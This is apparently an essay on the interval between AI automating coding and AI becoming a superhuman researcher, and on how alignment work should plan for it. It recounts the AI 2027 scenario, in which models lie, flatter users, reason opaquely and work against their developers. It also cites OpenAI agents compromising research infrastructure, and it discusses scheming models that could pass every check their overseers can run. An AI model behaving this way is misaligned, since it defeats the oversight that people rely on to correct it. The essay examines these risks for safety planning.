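In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was around May 2028 for AC and the end of that year for SAR, roughly seven months later. The gap between the medians need not equal the median time from AC to SAR, but it gives a rough idea of that time. In November the group moved its SAR forecast into 2027, before the August date for AC. SAR cannot come before AC by definition, so the AC forecast must have moved earlier too.

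If no company had an AC on 10 November 2026 and SAR arrives by the end of 2027, the interval between them is less than 14 months. If SAR arrives in February 2027, the interval is at most about three months.

How much of the time remaining belongs to the interval depends on how close AC is, and the autumn's estimates of uplift disagree wildly about that. They can replace Kokotajlo's 2 in the August calculation, starting from October 2026. (They refer to research labour in general, so the uplift for coding alone is probably higher.)

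| Estimate of current uplift | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| 12, from Anthropic's staff polls | February 2027 |
| 10, from Cotra's argument | March 2027 |
| 1.3, from OpenAI's survey | April 2029 |

If Anthropic's staff are right, AC is a few months away. Extrapolating from their reports puts SAR in mid-2028, so the interval between the two could last well over a year. If OpenAI's survey is more accurate, SAR in 2027 looks very unlikely, because the coding it requires would not be automated by then.

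The filtered model suggests a third possibility, that AI may now have median taste while companies still depend on their engineers. In Kokotajlo's version of the December model, AI reached median taste a few months after AC. If engineering problems delay AC for much longer, the first AC will have taste well above the median and need to improve less. The November evidence therefore favours a shorter interval than the forecasters expected a year earlier, mainly because taste seems to have come sooner relative to coding.

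Some of the forecasters doubted very short intervals. In August, Halstead adjusted the model's results for the longer interval from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a six-month minimum for this interval, because real research has more sequential steps than any model includes. In November, the group nevertheless gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

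### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Kokotajlo in a podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a probability of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

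Their main disagreement is about the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. For this to produce about ten years of progress in six months, each improvement has to help AI find the next one, and the process has to continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability, and puts it at 10% to 20% over the next three years.

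In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards the claim that progress will then explode. If progress has doubled through extra labour alone, compute cannot be as tight a limit as some economists have argued, but it could still become a tight limit later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so research on a fixed stock of chips would never find them.

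Erdil could therefore accept that a SAR will arrive within a few years and still expect full automation much later. Tadepalli makes the same distinction. People with long timelines usually argue that going from automated AI research to AI that is expert at everything requires data from the outside world, and METR did not study that step.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) stands between the two camps. He thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

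If chips limit what better decisions can achieve, as Erdil suspects, the wait between AC and SAR will also be longer, because improvements in AI's research taste will do less to speed up further improvements.

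## What would human researchers do between the two milestones?

In the forecasts, a few elite scientists direct the AI agents while most other researchers have less and less to contribute, however long the interval lasts. The AI 2027 story has the fullest description, and Manuel reposted its first half on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### From programmers to managers

In the story, OpenBrain trains a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. As they improve, the researchers' jobs change.

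| Chapter (2027) | Leading model | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, almost as good as the top engineers, with 25th-percentile taste | 3 times | Every researcher manages a team of AI agents |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times | Engineers stay on to manage the agents |
| June | Agent-3, after more training | 10 times | Only the best researchers still add much |
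| September | Agent-4, better at AI research than any person | 50 times | People can barely follow the work |

(These multipliers differ somewhat from the ones in the forecast behind the story.)

OpenBrain also uses its automated coding to build training tasks for the skills Agent-3 lacks, so some of the work people direct between the two milestones helps AI reach the second. In one kind of task, a thousand copies of Agent-3 work on a research challenge using a few hundred chips, with higher scores for more impressive progress.

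By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers no longer write code, but the models still have trouble matching some of their taste and planning. Many of these researchers' ideas are still useless, and the agents often reply at once with a report saying they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the agents have done, and work in shifts around the clock because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

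Those few people are still extremely valuable. In the June chapter, research is going 10 times as fast as people could manage alone, and losing them would cut that by 50%, to 5 times. That loss is five times the company's rate of progress without AI. The 50% is a guess about a fictional company, but it illustrates how good judgement could become more valuable while fewer people have any to add.

The story includes less about alignment researchers, who try to ensure that an AI has the goals its developers intended. In January, 200 people at OpenBrain know Agent-2's full capabilities. Of these, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment. 40 work on security, monitoring and preparing for dangerous capabilities, and 10 are executives.

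The alignment team trains Agent-3 to be honest and sees it lie less often, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The company's general attitude is that its methods seem to work and that critics have to prove otherwise. In September, tests suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. The safety team asks the leaders to stop using it until it has been tested further, but the leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

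### What researchers at AI companies do now

Researchers already work much as they do in the story's January chapter. Hvylya reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that his staff now "manage a group of Codex agents" instead of editing code all the time. Until recently, Pachocki had refused even to use autocomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase.

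OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is also a measure of quantity.

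People also ask each other for help less. At OpenAI, they post less in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with faulty experiments. One Anthropic employee regretted losing these small favours, each of which had created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness".

According to Anthropic, people keep an advantage in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested a small part of this using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another model, which knew how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

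These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. AI advice could therefore correct many of researchers' mistakes, but they would need to recognise when to take it, because following it every time would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

It is harder to tell how much more these researchers get done. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, that number would mean Anthropic benefits as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee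 could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a speed-up that large very unlikely.

METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The first-hand accounts are good evidence that researchers now spend their days differently, but much weaker evidence of how fast they work.

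### What stays scarce when code is cheap

When code takes almost no effort to produce, a company can try many more ideas, so it soon runs short of other things, such as compute for experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. If the supply had stayed fixed, researchers running more experiments would have had to make them smaller or wait longer to run them.

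Another limit is the ability to choose between ideas. Anthropic reports a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. Easier coding makes this worse, because a mediocre idea is now ready to run on chips as quickly as a good one.

The most serious shortage may be of people to check the AIs' work. In AI 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. If checking one copy's daily work takes one person three days, 1,000 people could keep up with about 330 copies, but OpenBrain runs 200,000. The company therefore has Agent-2 do much of the supervising, which makes the workload manageable but means that a less capable AI is supervising a more capable one.

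At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs that had slipped past human engineers and caused incidents on the Claude website, but it missed the rest.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that people outside AI companies also spend time following up on AI's work. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. If AI researchers behave similarly, checking will take the most time on difficult work that few people are qualified to check.

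Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the whole industry measure how much of the research AI does, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. The last two relate to these shortages and would help outsiders see whether checking and chips are keeping up with the supply of code.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. Setting directions might be a single-digit percentage of the work, and people could spend nearly all their time on it. If it is 5%, each person could direct up to 20 times as much research. Reaching that limit would require far more efficient use of chips, and researchers would have to spend almost no time checking Claude's work.

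### Two alignment projects

The effect on an alignment researcher depends heavily on the kind of work. Suppose two projects would each take 100 days without AI. The first is empirical, such as testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest. The second is conceptual, such as working out what it would mean for an AI to be honest about questions that people can't answer.

| Activity | Empirical project | Conceptual project |
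|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 days | 10 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 15 days | 0 days |
| Reading and writing | 10 days | 40 days |
| Choosing questions and working out the answers | 15 days | 50 days |

By Amdahl's law, making coding 30 times faster shortens the empirical project to 42 days, a speedup of about 2.4 times. The conceptual project still takes 90 days, a speedup of only 1.1 times.

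The rest of the work could shrink too. Researchers could rule out bad ideas with small pilot experiments before running expensive ones. AI could also help with reading and writing, which already account for over half of the average scientist's messages in the data from Liao and colleagues. But somebody has to check the AI's work. The next table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Empirical project | Conceptual project |
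|---|---|---|
| Coding is 30 times faster | 42 days (2.4 times as fast) | 90 days (1.1 times) |
| Pilot experiments halve the waiting | 34.5 days (2.9 times) | 90 days (1.1 times) |
| AI halves the time for reading and writing | 29.5 days (3.4 times) | 70 days (1.4 times) |
| Checking the AI's work takes 10 days | 39.5 days (2.5 times) | 80 days (1.2 times) |

With these made-up numbers, ten days of checking cancels most of the gain from the other two changes. An alignment researcher might therefore benefit more from a reliable way to check agents' work than from faster agents.

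Running several projects at once would also help. The empirical project originally needed the researcher's attention for 85 of its 100 days, but after all four changes it needs only 30 days of attention. A researcher who could fill every gap with other projects, and had enough chips, would finish about 2.8 times as many projects as before. The conceptual project leaves almost no gaps to fill.

AI could also help with the 50 days of thinking, for example by looking for holes in an argument. Scientists developing a specific question typically supply the idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. But AI's help may be least reliable for this kind of work. In the AI 2027 story, Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks because researchers can tell which answers are honest and train it accordingly. It still tells users what they want to hear on more philosophical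 questions, which are the kind a conceptual alignment researcher would ask.

### Why alignment could fall behind

The people making AI more capable get the same coding agents. If their projects are mostly coding, those projects speed up about as much as empirical alignment projects, and much more than conceptual ones. Suppose that making the next generation of models safe requires a year of conceptual work. At 1.1 times the usual speed, that work takes almost 11 months. If algorithmic progress is meanwhile four times as fast as usual, as in the story's March chapter, the models that alignment researchers have to understand will go through about three and a half years' worth of normal progress in that time.

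Some capability advances also make existing safety methods less useful. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds a way in March 2027 for Agent-3 to reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words. This makes the model more capable, but its developers can no longer follow its thinking by reading it. They have to ask the model for a summary or rely on limited tools for studying its internal workings. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the first AIs to automate research might still think mostly in plain English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.

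Capability research would probably also get more compute, because its results help a company compete. OpenAI's data from the summer of 2026 show that a company can give safety work priority, and that it is hard to slow research by restricting one model. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on its new Astra models went to runs that mainly tested safety and security improvements.

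On 7 August, evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers gave more to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Chips that one project can't use are valuable to another, so a company that wants alignment research to keep up may have to reserve compute for it.

OpenAI says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace. Pachocki went further in an essay published the same day as the company's report. According to Fortune, he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

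### Why cheap labour might favour safety research

Safety research often needs less compute than capability research. If a lack of chips holds capability researchers back, cheap AI labour could help safety researchers more. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how much faster they would work with ten times the compute, and the median answer was only 1.18 times. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median was towards the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times.

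The difference could be large. In the calculation behind AI 2027's multiplier for SAR, making everyone think and work 30 times faster on the same chips makes research at a leading company about 7 times faster. With the six safety researchers' own answers, research becomes about 14 times faster.

An informal poll of six people is very weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that everything researchers do speeds up, including their thinking, whereas only coding would be that fast between the two milestones. Conceptual research needs the least compute, but it also involves little coding, so it wouldn't gain much until AI had better judgement. The argument therefore applies more strongly after SAR than before it.

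During the interval, safety work that needs a lot of code but few chips should benefit most. Kokotajlo and Lifland list interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations among the areas that a large AI workforce could pursue quickly without costly experiments. A small team might build hundreds of tests for deception in the time it now takes to build ten, although people would still have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

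In one real example, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in around a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

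That is a small sum for a leading AI company, and the agents worked on a central problem in alignment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents skipped the part of the work that depends most on taste. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Cheap labour may produce many promising methods on small models, but to test them on the largest ones, safety researchers will need some of the same chips that capability researchers want.

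## How should alignment researchers plan for an interval of unknown length?

The forecasts estimate when AI will match the best people at making AI more capable. Alignment researchers also need to know when AI will match the best people at making AI safe, which may happen later. If so, alignment would still depend on human judgement after AI had taken over the rest of AI research.

### Does the order hold for alignment?

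Capability researchers can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't measure what they most want to know, which is how a powerful model will behave when it has the chance to do serious harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely give a model that chance. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger.

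In the paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call this kind of judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors when judging the result. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, since it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people do it reliably and can teach AI to do it.

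The main argument for expecting coding before taste was that companies can train AI on whatever they can check. The same argument implies that AI will acquire taste in capability research before taste in alignment research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), agrees with the premise in *An Alien Mind*, writing that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

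Alignment research varies a lot in how easy it is to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement improves | Make a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Find out whether punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes them or hides them |
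| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Work out how a future AI might deceive its developers, or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe |

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because other physicists could test its predictions.

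Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating what he calls empirical alignment research, the part that belongs to normal science. People have evaluated such work well in other sciences, and alignment experiments run at computer speed, often on few chips. He worries more about conceptual research, because people may not be able to tell when an AI has done it well. In philosophy and politics, people have argued for centuries without settling many of the main questions.

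AI might therefore develop taste in empirical alignment research at about the same time as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives, and taste in conceptual alignment research later. In between, AI would be improving itself without human researchers while people still did the hardest thinking about safety. That period would also include some of the fastest progress in the forecasts.

Carlsmith gives some reasons for optimism. AI that flatters its evaluators or cheats on tests also causes problems in capability research and drug development, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. The same problems could delay SAR. But he finds only limited comfort in this, because a company can repeat a wasted training run but may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

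He also thinks people may not need many conceptual advances to reach a useful halfway point, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might build it mostly through empirical work, much as they could build an AI physicist without first doing a lot of physics. The AI could then do the remaining conceptual research.

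### Where human guidance has already stopped helping

AI may already have enough research taste for alignment problems that come with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, invented training methods and tested them on small models. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour, and each agent could work for up to 48 hours.

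Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

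A second test is more relevant to the interval. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference to the results.

People did contribute something important by choosing how to measure success. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to improve on all of them without making the model less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, but when they optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. At least on these problems, researchers' time was better spent choosing benchmarks than suggesting methods.

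The forecast order does not hold for all alignment research. AI has developed some alignment taste before it can do all the coding, and it may not develop other parts until after SAR.

### TASTE: judging proposals without a score

*TASTE*, Anthropic's benchmark of judgement in AI safety, covers research that is harder to score. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. The proposals were all for empirical work that nobody had carried out, so there were no results to show which was better.

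Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not joined that discussion.

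At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it made strong confidence a better predictor of agreement. When a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, the other pair agreed 68% of the time. The causes of disagreement included different expectations about what would work (23%), different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21%), and misreadings of the proposal (17%).

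Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest comparisons:

- The same researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion.
- That researcher's scores had to differ by at least two points.
- No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. (Without this limit, one would have appeared in 40 of 166.)

This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

| Judge | Agreement with the chosen preferences |
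|---|---|
| Other human researchers | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low effort | 48% |
| Other models | Close to chance, the lowest about 41% |

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance and the ranking of the other models means little. Fable 5 did poorly partly because it misunderstood the task. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Human researchers agreed about 79% of the time on a larger set of such pairs, so the gap there is smaller.

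One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per judgement, without any discussion. People agreed much better than chance only after a discussion, so it is fair to conclude that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Fable 5 improved with more effort, so it might do better still with more time or a debate between several copies. The other models Baig and colleagues tested at different levels of effort did not consistently improve.

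Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment is right. TasteVal, the benchmark of experiment design, measures taste by how good a result a model gets from the same chips, whereas a model would lose a point on *TASTE* for preferring an excellent but unfashionable proposal. The low initial agreement also casts some doubt on the idea that human taste will be the valuable input during the interval. The best alignment researchers may have excellent taste that ten minutes with an AI-written proposal didn't reveal, or the field may not yet know which of its projects are good.

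### What to do before an interval of each length

The AI 2027 calculation gave a 15% chance of no interval and a central estimate of about four months. More pessimistic inputs lengthen the estimate to several years. The best current use of an alignment researcher's time depends on which estimate is right.

| Work | No interval | About four months | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas and success criteria | Finish beforehand | Finish beforehand, because they decide what the agents work on | Start now and revise |
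| Ways to check AI judgement | Only methods that already work will help | Build beforehand, then test on a large scale | Improve with each generation of models |
| Training people in taste | Helps only if they finish before automated coding arrives | Too late to begin once the interval starts | Worth a large investment |
| Large empirical programmes | Limited to what people and present agents can do | One or two, planned in advance | Many, with time to repeat surprising results |

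There will be no interval if the AI that masters coding also masters research. People would never have a period with unlimited programmers in which they still made the research decisions, so they would have to finish everything they want to contribute before that AI arrives. Success criteria are especially valuable to prepare because the AI may soon propose its own. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a subtle flaw in an AI-made measure would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

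Researchers can prepare with little effort by keeping good records. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, drafts and code from a finished project and testing whether an AI can continue the work as well as the researchers did. The test requires projects the AI has never seen, so someone has to save the records and keep them out of its training data. Researchers can start now, while it is still possible to create an untouched record of work done in 2026.

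**An interval of about four months** would be long enough to use automated coding but not to decide what to use it for. In the invented example of two 100-day projects, automated coding and other help cut the empirical one to about 40 days and the conceptual one to 80. Four months would allow three rounds of experiments, each building on the last, but only one and a half rounds of conceptual work. A team that spent the first month choosing an agenda would use up a quarter of its time. Someone who began a four-month fellowship at the start of the interval would finish as it ended.

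The most useful programme might be to study how to check research done by AI. Carlsmith suggests hiding recent results in string theory from an AI and seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. If they can, people may be able to get good work from an AI in a subject they can't judge directly. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. Such experiments need a lot of code and labour, which would be plentiful during the interval, but relatively little human thinking once someone has designed them.

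An interval of several years would favour investing in people and institutions. Researchers acquire judgement through years of experience and mentoring, and a field would also have time to discover that an early result was wrong. Resolution, a non-profit that began in 2026, plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to combine mathematical theory with automated experiments. It could do much more of this in a long interval than in a short one. It also admits that recruiting experienced researchers may make it harder for other new groups to find leaders.

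For training people, the length of the interval matters less than the time left until AI can replace their judgement. Someone who starts a two-year apprenticeship now would finish in time to be useful if automated coding arrived in three years and the interval lasted four months, but too late if coding arrived next month and the interval lasted a year. The group's November 2026 forecasts put SAR in 2027, which would leave too little time for long training programmes regardless of the interval's length.

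When the interval begins, nobody will know how long it will last, and people may not even agree that it has begun. It therefore makes sense to start by writing success criteria, saving records and building ways to check AI judgement, since this work helps in all three cases. Large programmes can wait until coding is cheaper, provided their designs and their share of the chips are ready by then.

### Using AI labour for alignment

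The leading companies intend to use AI heavily in their safety work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's first priority is to create an AI that can do AI research and to work on alignment with its help, while keeping people involved in how AI improves. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research was increasingly important for safety to keep pace. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all relied more on AI as it improved.

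Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built Anthropic's earlier automated alignment researchers, argue that agents could take over well-specified problems and free people for the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgement. There are far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from that work.

Carlsmith's basic reason for using AI in safety research is that if AI speeds up capability research while safety depends on a small number of slow humans, those humans will probably run out of time. He also argues that aiming for an alignment MVP, an aligned AI as good as a top human researcher, is no harder than having people solve the whole problem, because anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP. That AI could then help with the rest.

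Geoffrey Irving, who co-founded Resolution after serving as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, thinks the companies' plans could work but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that all the companies' evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He expects a sudden change when models pass human ability, and doubts that good behaviour before that point guarantees good behaviour afterwards. He gave the example of Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

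The interviewer suggested to Irving that Sparrow was a weak model and that better models generalise better. Irving accepted that this may be the trend but thought companies were relying on it too much. He recalled having the same disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019.

The plan also depends on companies following through. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, notes that none of them has committed a specific share of its AI labour to safety while AI is automating research. During a four-month interval, a company that had not already reserved chips for safety work would have to take them from its most valuable capability projects, just when its competitors were moving fastest.

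### Preparing before the interval

Bowkis and colleagues accept automating alignment research but think it needs a lot of preparation. Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that its successor is safe. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make errors that a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not think to check for. For example, it might give a secret test of deception a file name that reveals the test's purpose.

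They want researchers to solve this before AI does most of the work. Besides testing AI on finished projects, they propose having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. They also suggest testing AI on forecasts of events that depend on one another, since a safety assessment has to combine evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Resolution is preparing by working on theory. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions, though real models may not quite meet those assumptions. A proof would give researchers a way to reject bad ideas besides running experiments. The organisation says current models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove, so it plans to rely on human taste and record how people use it. It is not confident that this will work in time. Irving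 also co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper with three others, so the paper and Resolution's plan are not independent.

The case for preparing early is strongest if the interval is short. Its weakness is that today's models may be poor substitutes for later ones. Irving's own example is debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge it. Current models can argue coherently for only a few exchanges, so researchers may learn little from them about models that can argue for hours.

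### Slowing or pausing development

When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of SAR into 2027, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or slow it substantially. They argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that a misaligned one that then improved itself would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. China could also probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. They want the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

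The group had already proposed a longer delay in July. Its *AI 2040* plan would put off superintelligence until 2040, which Kokotajlo said would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence creates, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and therefore wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

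This position overlaps with the companies' own. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he wants both automated alignment research and slowdowns. Carlsmith also thinks restraint is extremely important, because even an excellent automated researcher needs time to work.

The main objection is that a pause may be impossible to arrange. Irving said the right time to slow down would be "now", but he thought it would be hard for one company to do alone. Carlsmith doubts that a long global pause is achievable and doesn't want to depend on one. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is the need to protect computer systems from other people's AI, which may require very capable models.

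The timing of a slowdown would affect what researchers could do with it. If companies paused before automating coding, people would have more time to prepare, but only with today's agents. If they paused between automated coding and SAR, alignment researchers could use vast amounts of cheap coding while human judgement still mattered. The second kind of pause could be more productive per month, but it would also be riskier, because companies would have to recognise the moment and stop when the next advance might be only weeks away. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports a letter from employees of AI companies, arguing that people can disagree about whether to slow down now and still agree that companies and governments should build the ability to do so in advance.

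### Judging an AI with better judgement

At the end of the interval, people have to decide whether to rely on AI's research judgement instead of their own. A company can test that judgement in capability research by using it and seeing whether its models improve, but in alignment, people have to decide whether an AI is right about safety when it may understand the question better than they do.

Measuring an AI's agreement with experts stops working once its judgment is better than theirs. Suppose alignment researchers compare 100 pairs of proposals and their shared opinion is correct for 80 of them. An AI that copies their opinion scores 100%, while one that judges every pair correctly scores only 80%. A high score on a benchmark like *TASTE* could therefore show that an AI had caught up with people, but not that it had overtaken them.

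Carlsmith says people can also get evidence by examining the work itself, with help from other AIs, or the process that produced it. A detective might believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one so good, but that reasoning fails if the suspect is a superintelligence.

Researchers could train an AI on easy problems and test whether it does well on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems that are harder still. This assumes that the AI isn't scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals, because a scheming AI could behave well on every problem it knew people could check.

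Even good evidence is hard to combine. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which would always clear an honest model but would also clear a scheming one half the time. All ten find nothing wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss scheming, the chance of scheming is still about 9%. A shared mistake is plausible if the same AI designed all ten studies, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might never notice it.

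Carlsmith points out a middle option, in which people let automated alignment research run and intervene only when they see a problem, even if the AI is better at the research than they are. Cotra warns that people will slow the work down if they check everything, but may give AI the power to take over if they stop checking. A company could check a random sample of the work and every result that its safety case depended on, but it would need people who could identify those results.
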